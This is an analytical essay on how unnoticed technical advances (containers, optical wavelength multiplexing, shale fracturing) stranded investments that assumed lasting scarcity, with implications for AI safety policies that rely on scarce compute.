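# Quiet technical advances that broke strategic plans, and what they imply for AI safety strategies built on scarce compute

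## What counts as a quiet advance that breaks a plan?

Governments and companies often commit money for decades on the belief that some input, such as fuel, network capacity or harbour space, will stay scarce or expensive. Now and then a new technique makes that belief false. The technique counts as a quiet advance if it was public but the people whose plans depended on the belief gave it little weight. The best-known examples are the shipping container, wavelength multiplexing (sending many colours of light down one optical fibre), hydraulic fracturing for natural gas, and LED lighting. Several current proposals for keeping artificial intelligence safe depend on a similar belief, that powerful AI will keep needing computing power that few people have.

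New York's harbour is one example. On 26 April 1956 the first container ship, a converted tanker called the Ideal X, left Port Newark in New Jersey for Houston. The New York Times headline the next day was "Tanker to Carry 2-Way Loads", according to the notes to *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2006). *Mobilizing the Metropolis*, a history of the Port of New York Authority, the two-state agency that ran Port Newark, describes the agency's annual report as mentioning the new service with "modest fanfare". Less than three months after the voyage, the agency began work on Pier 11 in Brooklyn, the first part of an $85 million programme to replace 25 old piers, according to the Brooklyn Daily Eagle article in Red Hook WaterStories' *The Construction of Pier 11, 1956*. The city government was also rebuilding its own piers.

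The economist Peter Orszag writes in *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization* that New York spent the equivalent of billions of present-day dollars on piers in those years. In 1960 more than 75% of the cargo entering the New York area came ashore in Manhattan or Brooklyn, but by 1970 almost two-thirds came through New Jersey.

### Critical assumptions

Until the 1950s, ships carried general cargo as loose crates, sacks and barrels, which dockers moved by hand, so merchants and factories clustered near the docks. Containers need open land beside the ship for cranes, boxes and lorries, and Manhattan had almost none. The city's programme therefore depended on cargo handling staying much as it was. This was a critical assumption, meaning a belief that, if false, makes a plan fail or need redoing.

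*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. It defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current plans or operations, and counts an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in them. Dewar's later book of the same title calls the important ones "load-bearing". Most load-bearing assumptions are harmless because nothing likely to happen will overturn them. The dangerous ones are also vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event within the period of the plan could make them false.

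Planners seldom write these beliefs down. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised to hear this and agreed that the firm should consider a downturn, but the market fell before it had finished doing so. Dewar says success makes the problem worse, because an organisation whose plan works tends to forget what the plan depended on and stop questioning it. Planners may fail to weigh public news because they don't know they hold the belief it contradicts.

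### Four tests and a counterfactual check

With hindsight almost any failed project can look like a victim of technology. A case counts here only if it passes four tests.

1. There was a committed plan. Someone had put money, law or policy behind it, so that changing course would cost something. A forecast or a speech is not enough.
2. The plan had a critical assumption, which a reader can identify from the plan's own documents, its budget or its design. Manhattan's narrow piers are evidence of what their builders expected to unload there.
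3. A technical advance made that assumption false. If a recession, a strike or a change in the law did the damage, the case belongs elsewhere.
4. The advance had low salience when the planners committed themselves. Salience is the attention that the planners gave to the advance, whatever attention it got from engineers or the trade press. The advance also had to be public, since nobody can fault a planner for missing a secret.

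The fourth test is the hardest to apply, because salience varies between planners and over time. The Port Authority bought 450 acres of tidal marsh at Elizabeth, New Jersey, in 1955, and *Mobilizing the Metropolis* describes it as already working out how containers might affect shipping. It was very unlikely to have been surprised by them, so its Brooklyn piers are a weaker example than the city's piers. The world's first dedicated container terminal opened at Elizabeth in 1962, so when the city rebuilt a terminal near 14th Street in 1963, the container was no longer a quiet advance for anyone in the harbour. The later spending looks more like stubbornness or politics than inattention.

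A case that passes all four tests still needs a counterfactual check of whether the plan would have failed without the advance. New York's piers, for example, had problems besides containers. The notes to *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* cite a 1963 estimate by the city's own port council that handling general cargo cost ten dollars a ton in New York and five in Baltimore. Waterman, a large shipping line, had moved from Brooklyn to Port Newark before any container ship sailed. The piers would probably have lost trade anyway, though more slowly and less completely.

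A related question is whether foresight would have helped. *Mobilizing the Metropolis* argues that even if the city had understood the container, its disadvantages were "nearly insurmountable". That leaves open how the piers would have fared in a world without containers. Answers to both questions are useful. Even if the city could not have kept its port, foresight could still have saved it money.

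New York was left with stranded investment, meaning assets that lose most of their planned value before they have paid for themselves. Definitions vary by profession. Caldecott's *Introduction to Special Issue* quotes the International Energy Agency, which counts investments that can no longer earn a return before the end of the economic life their owners assumed. Caldecott's own definition is broader and covers any unanticipated or premature write-down. The rebuilt terminal near 14th Street fits both definitions, since it was effectively unusable by the mid-1970s.

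Stranding is also common. Railways stranded canals and steamships stranded sailing ships, and Caldecott treats such losses as a regular part of economic growth. A stranded asset is therefore a reason to look for a quiet advance, but it doesn't prove there was one. Some broken plans also strand nothing. For example, a government that restricts exports of a scarce material may have built nothing that could be stranded when its rivals no longer need the material.

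### Two ways for scarcity to end

A plan built on scarcity can break when the scarce input becomes abundant. Wavelength multiplexing made network capacity abundant by letting one fibre carry what had needed many, and hydraulic fracturing did the same for American natural gas. A plan can also break when a substitute removes the need for the input, even if the input stays scarce. Berths close to Manhattan's warehouses stayed scarce after container shipping began in 1956, but shippers stopped needing them.

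The difference affects where a planner should look for warning. Growing abundance of an input tends to show up in its price and production figures, which the people who rely on it already follow. A substitute often comes from another trade. For example, Malcom McLean, the man behind the Ideal X, ran a trucking company.

Scarcity also gives people a reason to end it. In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when one input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, an idea called induced innovation. W. E. G. Salter objected that a competitive firm wants to cut its total costs and, in equilibrium, pays for each input what its last unit adds to the value of output. Every input is then equally expensive relative to what it adds, so the firm has no special reason to save any particular one.

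The evidence does not support the simplest version of Hicks's idea. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* tested it on household appliances after two decades of rising energy prices. Technical change had halved the combined purchase and running cost of air conditioning and cut that of water heating by about a fifth, but the overall rate of innovation appeared to be independent of energy prices. Hicks's claim was about the direction of invention, not its pace, so this result does not refute him.

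Induced innovation matters most for plans that deliberately keep an input scarce. Denying a rival a material raises its price for that rival, which gives the rival a reason to look for the advance that would break the plan. A plan that only expects scarcity, as New York's did, does not itself create that incentive.

### Quiet advances and sudden ones

A quiet advance need not be sudden. Salience concerns attention and suddenness concerns the trend, and the two can come apart in either direction.

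*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made a hundred years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the advance came 95 years early. The group calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate and a larger one large.

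AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the performance of optical fibre between 1975 and 2000, measured as capacity multiplied by distance, and none in total bandwidth across the Atlantic between 1956 and 2018. Yet fibre is a standard example of a technical advance that upset investors' plans. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were a jump of roughly seven thousand years' progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and no military planner could have overlooked them after August 1945.

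Steady progress can catch planners out because plans are long and growth compounds. If the cost of an input halves every two years, it falls to about a thousandth of its starting level after twenty, with no sudden jump. A twenty-year plan based on today's cost, or even on a cautious straight-line forecast, will be badly wrong without any breakthrough being reported. Planners looking for warning signs therefore need to track smooth trends as well as dramatic announcements.

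### Why the question matters for AI policy

AI policy has its own scarce input, compute, which is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) calls it "a critical ingredient" for developing and deploying them. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model, not the number performed per second. The EU AI Act's *AI Act Documents* also measure general-purpose models by the cumulative computation used in training.

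Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why compute attracts regulators. Big data centres are easy to detect, officials can count computing power, and only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips. Sellers can also withhold chips in a way that nobody can withhold an idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium.

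All this works only while dangerous systems need a lot of compute, and that could change in both of the ways described above. Chips could become cheap and widespread, or better algorithms could reach the same capability with far fewer of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also raises the worry about induced innovation, listing progress on low-compute algorithms among the responses that chip controls encourage.

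Some planners know this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that continued innovation "could dramatically lower" the compute needed for a given level of capability, and its draft agreement would restrict AI research partly for that reason. Such an advance would not be quiet for the drafters, but it might be for the legislators and officials who adopt compute-based rules, so salience has to be judged separately for each planner.

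### Base rates and the missing denominator

How much AI planners should worry depends on how often quiet advances break plans. That frequency is a base rate, the share of cases in a defined set where an event happens. The set is called the reference class, and it must include cases where the event did not happen. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes the standard procedure. A forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

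Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to show the value of checking how similar projects turned out. Kahneman belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a new school curriculum, and the members estimated that they needed between 18 and 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken at least seven years, but had not thought to use these facts before. The team carried on and took eight more years.

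The container, fibre, gas and lighting cases cannot serve as a reference class for how often such plans fail, because they are famous only because the plans failed. Four failures would be a rate of one in five among twenty such plans, but one in five thousand among twenty thousand. We don't know how many plans succeeded while relying on something staying scarce, and few people write histories of those. AI Impacts had a milder form of the same problem. It looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it offers its results only as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

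Flyvbjerg says a reference class should be broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough that its members resemble the project, and he concedes that this is harder to achieve with new and unfamiliar technologies. A class of all large investments that assumed a stable price for some input would be big, but most of its members would have little in common with an agreement to control AI chips. Attempts by governments to keep a strategic input from their rivals are a much closer match, but there are far fewer of them.

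## How did wavelength multiplexing turn scarce bandwidth into a glut?

In the mid-1990s telephone companies treated long-distance bandwidth as scarce. By 2002 there was far more of it than customers wanted to buy, and several of the companies that had built it were bankrupt. Wavelength multiplexing explains most of the surplus but less of the bankruptcies, because the builders had also believed false claims about how fast Internet traffic was growing.

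### Amplifying many colours at once

A fibre carries data as pulses of infrared laser light. The pulses fade as they travel, and after a couple of hundred kilometres a receiver can no longer detect them. Operators used to solve this by placing regenerators along the route, in which a light detector turned the faint pulses into a voltage, a circuit amplified the voltage, and another laser sent the pulses onward.

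Several colours of light, each carrying its own stream of data, can share a fibre much as radio stations share the air. But a light detector cannot tell colours apart, so sixteen arriving together produce one scrambled signal, as MIT Technology Review's *Wavelength Division Multiplexing* (1999) explained. Operators would have had to separate the colours at every stop and pass each through its own regenerator. On a route with ten stops, sixteen colours would have needed 160 regenerators, compared with ten for one colour. Instead, operators mostly sent data faster on a single colour or lit another fibre.

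The erbium-doped fibre amplifier removed the need for a separate regenerator for each colour. It is a length of glass fibre containing a little of the metal erbium. A semiconductor laser shines into the fibre and excites the erbium ions, giving them extra energy. When a signal photon with a wavelength near 1,550 nanometres passes an excited ion, the ion releases that energy as a second photon of the same wavelength. Those two photons trigger the release of more, and the signal can easily leave a hundred times stronger than it entered. Erbium amplifies light across a band of roughly 1,530 to 1,565 nanometres, which is also where glass fibre loses the least light. The same piece of fibre therefore amplifies every colour in the band, and each colour keeps its own data.

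The colours hardly interfere with one another, even though they all draw on the same erbium ions. Digonnet explains why in *Erbium-Doped Fiber Amplifier*. An ion stays excited for about 5 to 10 milliseconds, while the data pulses switch on and off billions of times a second. The number of excited ions can't change that quickly, so a pulse in one colour doesn't change the strength of the others. A team at the University of Southampton reported the first erbium amplifier of this kind in 1987, and firms began selling them in 1992.

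### From one channel to eighty

Ciena, a start-up in Maryland, began shipping a multiplexing system in May 1996. It sent 16 channels, each a different colour of light carrying up to 2.4 gigabits (billion bits) per second, over one pair of fibres. Until then, the busiest routes had run at about 2.5 gigabits per second on each fibre, so Ciena's equipment multiplied their capacity by about 16. Lucent and Pirelli introduced similar systems the same year.

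In September 1998 Lucent delivered an 80-channel system to AT&T. Each channel was also getting faster. *Fiber bandwidth glut* (Newman, 2001) describes carriers installing channels of 10 gigabits per second, some with 80 channels per fibre, for a total of 800 gigabits per second, or 320 times the capacity of the old single channel. In March 2001 the equipment maker Alcatel reported a demonstration at 3,000 gigabits per second through 7,380 kilometres of fibre, enough to cross the Atlantic.

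All this worked on fibre already in the ground. Operators changed the equipment at the ends of the route and at the amplifier sites, and sometimes added parts to correct the way pulses spread out as they travel. In Ciena's *40-Channel DWDM System Delivering 100 Gb/s of Capacity*, Sprint said it would raise the capacity of some routes 16-fold without adding cable.

Newman gives the example of a cable with 120 fibres between two cities, 60 in each direction. With 80 channels of 10 gigabits per second on every fibre, it could carry 48,000 gigabits per second each way. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) gives an estimate by Andrew Odlyzko, a former AT&T researcher, that total traffic on American Internet backbones averaged about 300 gigabits per second in late 2002. One such cable could have carried 160 times that traffic.

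### Borrowing against scarcity

The established carriers were adding fibre slowly. The American telecoms regulator, the FCC (1996), estimated that long-distance carriers added only about 8% to theirs during 1995. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the industry to more competition, and newcomers did much of the building that followed. According to Lightwave's *Year 2000 fiber deployment in North America*, thirteen new carriers lit networks between 1997 and 1999. AT&T, MCI, Sprint and WorldCom had nearly three-quarters of the fibre in 1996 but only 30% in 1999.

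The newcomers needed bandwidth to stay expensive. Jack Grubman, a prominent Wall Street telecoms analyst, told investors that it "will be chronically scarce" (Odlyzko, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*). James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts in a discussion of the company's third-quarter 2000 results that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre in the United States could not possibly keep up (Odlyzko, *Internet growth*).

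Lenders had accepted the argument. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* reports that one speaker at an industry forum in March 2001 estimated the dubious loans for new fibre at about $250 billion. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. It was the fifth-largest bankruptcy in American history.

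### Odlyzko's arithmetic

Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, breaks the glut into its parts, using figures for American long-distance networks from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001.

| Quantity | Growth over four years |
|---|---|
| Miles of fibre | about 5 times |
| Capacity of each fibre, from multiplexing | about 100 times |
| Potential capacity (5 × 100) | about 500 times |
| Actual demand | about 4 times |

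Without multiplexing, supply would have grown fivefold, close to the fourfold growth in demand. Multiplexing raised the growth in potential capacity to 500-fold, or 125 times the growth in demand. Even if nobody had laid another mile of fibre, the new equipment would have raised potential capacity 100-fold, or 25 times the growth in demand.

The factor of 100 is rough. A carrier that moved from one channel of 2.5 gigabits to 80 channels of 10 multiplied its capacity by 320, while a carrier that already had Ciena's 16 channels multiplied it by 20. The factors also compare growth without accounting for how full the networks were at the start. The networks seem to have been fairly full, since an analyst told MIT Technology Review that multiplexing had arrived just "as older fiber cables were getting filled".

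Adding up three kinds of traffic reproduces the demand figure. At the end of 1997, voice calls took 45% of long-distance bandwidth and were growing by 10% a year. Private lines and other business data networks took another 45% and were growing by 40% a year. The Internet took the remaining 10% and was doubling every year. At those rates, 100 units of demand would have grown in four years to 66 units of voice, 173 of business data and 160 of Internet traffic, for a total of 399, or about four times the original.

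### Doubling every three months

Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and 65,536-fold in four years. The Internet was only a tenth of the network in 1997, but at that rate it alone would have raised total demand more than 6,500-fold by the end of 2001. Potential capacity grew 500-fold, so a builder who believed the claim could have fully understood multiplexing and still expected a severe shortage.

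Traffic did grow about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the public discovered the Web. By 1997 it was again doubling about once a year. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, a colleague at AT&T, reported this in early 1998, but Hecht says few people in the industry paid much attention. MIT Technology Review printed roughly the correct rate in March 1999. The false rate appeared in more authoritative sources, including a WorldCom press release in February 1997 and a US Department of Commerce report in April 1998. On a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko (2010) pointed out that executives at UUNET, WorldCom's Internet subsidiary, had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network. Other people thought they meant all Internet traffic.

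Anyone could have checked the claim with arithmetic. Six years of doubling every three months would have multiplied the traffic of late 1994 by almost 17 million. Odlyzko divided that total among 500 million users, a generous estimate, and found that each would have had to average about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second at best, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

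When AT&T was a monopoly, it published its traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve its expansion plans. Once it had competitors, every carrier kept its figures private, and nobody knew the total traffic.

### Potential capacity and lit capacity

The 500-fold figure refers to what the fibre could have carried with the best equipment on every strand. Operators had lit only a small part of it by installing the necessary lasers and receivers. Leaving the rest dark was partly sensible, because most of the cost of a route is in digging and rights of way. Carriers therefore laid cheap spare strands, sometimes hundreds in one cable, and added the expensive terminal equipment one channel at a time.

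Laser Focus World reported estimates by the research firm TeleGeography that about 10% of fibres carried traffic and that operators had lit about 10% of the channels on those fibres, or about 1% of the potential capacity. Undersea cables, which have fewer fibres, had a smaller surplus. Across the Atlantic, operators had lit 2.7 of a possible 12.3 terabits (trillion bits) per second.

Even the lit capacity far exceeded demand. An analyst at the consultancy RHK estimated that traffic filled only 5% to 15% of the fully equipped Internet backbone. Some of the rest was headroom for peaks and breakdowns, and some existed because about 40 companies were running parallel networks. Optics & Photonics News' *Too Much Fiber* reports that many analysts denied there was a glut, arguing that traffic would keep doubling every year and fill the spare capacity. At that rate, a 125-fold surplus would take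 about seven years to fill, which is a long time for a company paying interest on its debt.

Dark fibre hurt its owners even while it lay unused, because any rival with a spare strand could add capacity for little more than the price of the terminals. That made it hard to charge enough to pay for the trenches. Some people in the industry expected low prices to rescue them by creating demand, a hope that has its counterpart in present arguments about AI computing. Newman, whose company made network switches, argued that a 50% cut in price would raise traffic by more than 50% and increase revenue. (Halving the price would in fact require traffic to double just to keep revenue level.)

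The British academic network JANET doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998. A press release described brisk use of the new link, but usage records showed that traffic had risen by less than a third (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001, *Growth of the Internet*).

In a 2023 message to the mailing list of NANOG, an association of North American network operators, Odlyzko gave his impression, without firm data, that much of the fibre laid around 2000 stayed unused because better fibre came on the market. Some carriers pulled the new fibre through empty conduits left over from the boom, so the digging was not all wasted.

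### Was it the technology or the forecasts?

Odlyzko blames the forecasts, arguing that technology "successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans" and that those plans ignored real demand. Odlyzko (2002), in *Roxane Googin's predictions and the telecom world*, also blames the competition that the 1996 Act unleashed. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, give technology more weight and argue that the boom and bust make sense only in the context of both technological and regulatory change.

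Odlyzko is right that the investment depended on a false traffic forecast. If investors had known that traffic was only doubling each year, they could have seen that new equipment on old fibre would cover it, and few of them would have paid for new national networks. But without multiplexing, the same forecast would have caused much smaller losses. Supply would have grown fivefold and demand fourfold, so prices would probably have held up, though shareholders who expected traffic to grow thousands of times over would still have been disappointed. This comparison assumes that builders would have laid as much fibre without multiplexing, which is doubtful, since each fibre would have earned less.

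In 2002 Odlyzko listed Global Crossing among companies without solid business plans, but the 2023 message describes a real plan, which he had learned about as a consultant in lawsuits after the crash. The company correctly assumed that demand would double every year. It also assumed, wrongly, that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. The myth of runaway traffic drew many rivals into the market, and Global Crossing's expansion into land networks made things worse.

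Global Crossing's first Atlantic cable, Atlantic Crossing 1, used multiplexing from the start, with four channels on each fibre pair and room for 16. Multiplexing did not surprise the company, but it gave each new rival a lot of capacity to sell.

### Who gained

Wavelength multiplexing at first helped carriers that already had fibre in the ground, such as AT&T, MCI and Sprint, because they could add capacity without laying expensive new cable. Their advantage did not last, because Ciena and its competitors would sell the same equipment to anyone. Long-distance carriers also suffered in the crash, though Odlyzko traces much of their trouble to a fall in voice-call prices that began before the Internet boom.

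The equipment makers' gains were large but brief. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, was worth $181 billion at its peak in 2000 and later only a few billion. The more lasting gains went to the buyers of bandwidth. Odlyzko noted in 2002 that cheap long-distance transport let new companies start local carriers without first building a national network.

### Applying the four tests

The new networks were certainly committed plans, and what Grubman and Crowe told investors is good evidence of the critical assumption. The third test, that a technical advance made the assumption false, is only partly met, because scarcity depends on both supply and demand, and the builders were wrong about both.

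Most of the networks fail the test of low salience because multiplexing was no longer a quiet advance when they were built. It was quiet in the early and mid-1990s, when long-distance carriers were laying little fibre. *The Golden Age of Optical Fiber Amplifiers* (Desurvire, 1994) described the amplifier to readers of a physics magazine, and Ciena had only 49 employees in October 1995 (Reference for Business, *CIENA Corporation*). By August 1997 Ciena had supply agreements with Sprint, WorldCom and AT&T (Ciena, 1997), and most of the borrowing and digging came later.

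By 1999 optics was a stock-market craze. Attendance at the industry's main conference rose from 8,446 in 1998 to 37,806 in 2001. MIT Technology Review quoted the computer scientist David Clark in 1999 as predicting, "We're going to drown in fiber." Investors were buying shares because of the technology, but they ignored the publicly known growth rate of traffic.

A smaller case may fit the tests better. In the early and mid-1990s NTT, the main Japanese telephone company, and some North American carriers laid fibre designed to stop pulses from spreading at wavelengths near 1,550 nanometres. This fibre was ideal for one fast channel, but when it carried several, they travelled in step and mixed, producing stray wavelengths that corrupted the data. The carriers had paid extra for the property that made their fibre bad at multiplexing. Laser Focus World reported in 2003 that NTT was almost the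 only customer for amplifiers in a longer wavelength band, where multiplexing did work on this fibre.

Even this case is uncertain, because NTT's own laboratory helped pioneer the erbium amplifier and reported an important version of it in 1989. The advance could have been quiet only to the people at NTT who chose the cable.

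## How did shale gas strand the plan to import natural gas?

Unlike the builders of fibre networks, who overestimated demand, the companies that prepared in the 2000s to import natural gas into the United States underestimated American supply. In most years Americans used more gas than the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, had projected, according to its review of its past forecasts, *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026). The importers expected American wells to fall further and further behind demand, but within a few years a cheaper way of extracting gas from shale, a dense rock that drillers had tapped on a small scale since the 1920s, proved them wrong.

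### Preparing for scarcity

Natural gas is too bulky to ship as a gas. At about minus 162°C it becomes liquefied natural gas (LNG), which takes up one six-hundredth of the space. Tankers can carry LNG to a terminal that warms it and feeds it into pipelines. *Liquefied Natural Gas (LNG) in U.S. Energy Policy* (Parfomak, 2005), a report for Congress, put the cost of an import terminal at $500 million to $1 billion and that of a liquefaction plant in the exporting country at another $2 billion to $3 billion. In 2002 LNG met less than 1% of American gas demand.

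Gas was cheap through most of the 1990s, at $1.50 to $2.50 per thousand cubic feet at the well. On 10 June 2003 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a committee of Congress that gas for delivery in July cost $6.31 per million British thermal units, roughly the energy in a thousand cubic feet. The same contract had sold for as little as $2.55 three years earlier. In his testimony, *Natural gas supply and demand issues* (Greenspan, 2003), he said that extra drilling seemed unable to raise output much, that Canada had little more to sell, and that the country would need "a major expansion of LNG terminal import capacity".

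The officials responsible for terminals agreed with Greenspan. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves terminals on land, had already exempted them from price regulation in December 2002 and stopped requiring owners to serve any company that wanted to use their terminals. An oil company could therefore build a terminal for its own gas. In December 2003 the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, invited energy ministers from 24 countries to a summit aimed at getting new terminals running.

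EIA's forecasts supported the plan. EIA (2002) projected that net imports, by pipeline and ship together, would rise from 3.6 trillion cubic feet in 2001 to 7.8 trillion in 2025, or 22% of demand. A year later, EIA (2003) lowered its projection of domestic output in 2025 by 2.8 trillion cubic feet, to 24.1 trillion. It also lowered projected net imports slightly, to 7.2 trillion, but more than doubled the portion arriving as LNG. EIA's *Reassessment of Liquefied Natural Gas Supply Potential* explained that more of the imports were expected to come by sea because Canada's energy regulator had cut its estimates of Canadian output. EIA's forecast of LNG imports kept rising until 2005 and had collapsed by the end of 2008.

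| Date of EIA forecast | LNG imports projected for 2025 (trillion cubic feet) |
|---|---|
| November 2002 | 2.1 |
| December 2003 | 4.8 |
| Early 2005 | 6.4 |
| December 2008 | 1.2 |

EIA expected domestic output to rise, but too slowly to keep up with demand. Many people in the industry thought instead that American production was entering a slow, terminal decline, as Russell Gold reported in the Wall Street Journal in February 2009.

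Companies responded quickly. Within a year of Greenspan's testimony, FERC listed plans for 40 new or expanded terminals in North America, and by March 2005 it listed 55. Parfomak counted more than 70 proposals in February 2005, including some in Canada, Mexico and the Bahamas, although EIA's forecast required only six to ten new terminals. American import capacity grew from 49 billion cubic metres a year in 2006 to 186 billion in 2013. The 2013 capacity, about 6.6 trillion cubic feet a year, was enough for the LNG imports that EIA had once projected for 2025.

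### Cracking the Barnett

The pores in shale connect so poorly that gas hardly flows to a well. In hydraulic fracturing, a crew pumps fluid down the well at a pressure high enough to crack the rock, which gives the gas a path. Sand in the fluid holds the cracks open. *A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States* (Wang and Krupnick, 2013) describes how a Texas company, Mitchell Energy, made this profitable in the Barnett shale near Fort Worth.

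Mitchell drilled its first Barnett well in 1981. By the mid-1980s it was fracturing with water thickened with gel, because thick fluid carries more sand and engineers believed they needed as much sand as they could afford. Fracturing a well cost $350,000 to $450,000, nearly half of the well's total cost. In 1996 the company fractured a well with far less gel than the theory required, and the well was an excellent producer.

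Mitchell's engineers then visited a Union Pacific company that was fracturing sandstone in East Texas with large volumes of plain water and very little sand, a method called slickwater. Mitchell began testing it in the Barnett in 1997, and it halved the cost of fracturing. The wells started out producing at about the same rate as before and produced more later on. Thin water reaches finer cracks than gel does, so it opens more rock to the well, and it leaves no gel behind to clog the cracks. The method was partly a revival, since drillers had commonly fractured with water before gels became popular in the late 1960s.

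In 1999 Mitchell also found that the Barnett held at least 2.5 times as much gas as the company had estimated eight years earlier. The company began fracturing an upper layer it had ignored and going back to old wells.

Nearly all of Mitchell's wells were vertical, so each one passed through only the thickness of the shale layer. A horizontal well turns and runs along the layer, so a crew can fracture the shale at many points. Oil companies had developed horizontal drilling, and in 1990 more than 99% of American horizontal wells were in oil formations. Devon Energy, which bought Mitchell in January 2002 for $3.5 billion, drilled five horizontal wells in the Barnett that year. Their initial production rates were 2.5 to more than 3.5 times those of Mitchell's recent vertical wells. The results became public through the Texas regulator in July 2003, a month after Greenspan's testimony, and 25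 other companies applied to drill more than 100 horizontal wells by the end of the year. The Barnett had 757 producing wells in 2000 and 12,157 in 2008.

Shale supplied 1.6% of American gas in 2000, 4.1% in 2005 and 23.1% in 2010, according to the EIA series that Wang and Krupnick use. Its share was 78% in 2023, according to a later EIA count, *How much shale gas is produced in the United States?* (2024).

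### How a modest error became a huge one

The 2025 retrospective found that from the late 2000s gas output grew faster than EIA had projected in nearly every version of its forecasts. In some years it exceeded even the version that assumed unusually plentiful oil and gas. Net imports fell faster than projected. The review gives no average errors, but an earlier EIA edition, covering forecasts made from 1994 to 2022, found that projections missed gas output by 11.3% on average and net imports by 284.9%. The second figure is inflated because net imports fell to zero and then turned negative as the country became a net exporter, and even a small error is a large percentage of a number near zero.

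Even without that distortion, imports are harder to forecast than output, because they are the difference between two much larger quantities. In December 2003, EIA forecast that the country would use 31.3 trillion cubic feet in 2025 and produce 24.1 trillion, leaving 7.2 trillion to import. Output 11.3% above the forecast, which was only the average error, would add 2.7 trillion cubic feet and cut the need for imports by 38%. If LNG imports were cut first, they would fall by 57%. Output 30% above the forecast would end the need for imports.

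Actual US gas output was about 38 trillion cubic feet in 2023, over 50% more than EIA had projected for 2025. Three shale regions alone produced about 22.2 trillion cubic feet in 2025 (Pipeline & Gas Journal, *US gas supply tightrope three basins hold the market together*), nearly as much as EIA had projected for the whole country.

EIA's 2004 outlook included a "rapid technology" case in which the main measures of drilling progress improved 50% faster than expected. Even in that case, EIA projected LNG imports of 3.8 trillion cubic feet in 2025, compared with 4.8 trillion in its main forecast. A company that tested its planned terminal against this case would probably still have built it. EIA was right to test faster technical progress, but the range it considered was far too narrow.

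### Who lost money

Cheniere Energy, a Houston company, had the most exposed business plan. Its chief executive, Charif Souki, decided in 2000 to build import terminals along the Gulf of Mexico and charge other companies to use them. Cheniere's shares rose from about $10 in 2004 to about $44 in 2006. Its terminal at Sabine Pass, on the border of Texas and Louisiana, opened in April 2008 and received three tankers by the end of the year. The company laid off more than half of its 360 staff and had to borrow at 12% interest. By February 2009 its shares were below $5.

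Cheniere shared the loss with Total and Chevron, which had together reserved half of the terminal's capacity under long-term contracts that required them to pay whether or not they used it. Cheniere had kept the other half to import gas on its own account, and that half earned nothing.

Developers in Qatar had also built liquefaction plants partly to supply the American market. *Global LNG capacities rising to meet increasing demand* (True, 2011) reports that Qatar Petroleum International had a 70% share of Golden Pass, a large import terminal in Texas. Golden Pass received its first cargo in October 2010, when shale already supplied nearly a quarter of American gas. The plants in Qatar lost much less value than the terminal because tankers could take their gas to Europe or Asia, while the terminal could only receive gas that someone wanted to sell in Texas.

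The largest single loss was at a company that imported no gas. In October 2007 the investment firms KKR and TPG and a fund run by Goldman Sachs bought the Texas electricity company TXU for about $45 billion, including its debts. Gas-fired power stations usually set the price of electricity in Texas, so expensive gas raised the income of TXU's coal and nuclear plants without raising their costs. When gas became cheap, the plants' income fell but the debt from the buyout remained. The company, renamed Energy Future Holdings, filed for bankruptcy in April 2014 owing more than $40 billion. By comparison, the six terminals that Gold counted as built by early 2009 would have cost no more than about $6 billion at Parfomak's prices.

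Developers spent little on most of the planned import terminals because they dropped them before construction, when they needed only land options and permits. The TXU buyers, by contrast, committed all their money on one day.

### From import to export

Some terminals later found a use, because American gas was soon so much cheaper than gas abroad that owners wanted to export it. At a Brookings (2012) event, a speaker said a serious debate in Washington about large LNG exports had been "unthinkable less than a decade ago". EIA (2012) reported that by April that year nine companies or groups had applied to export a total of 14 billion cubic feet a day.

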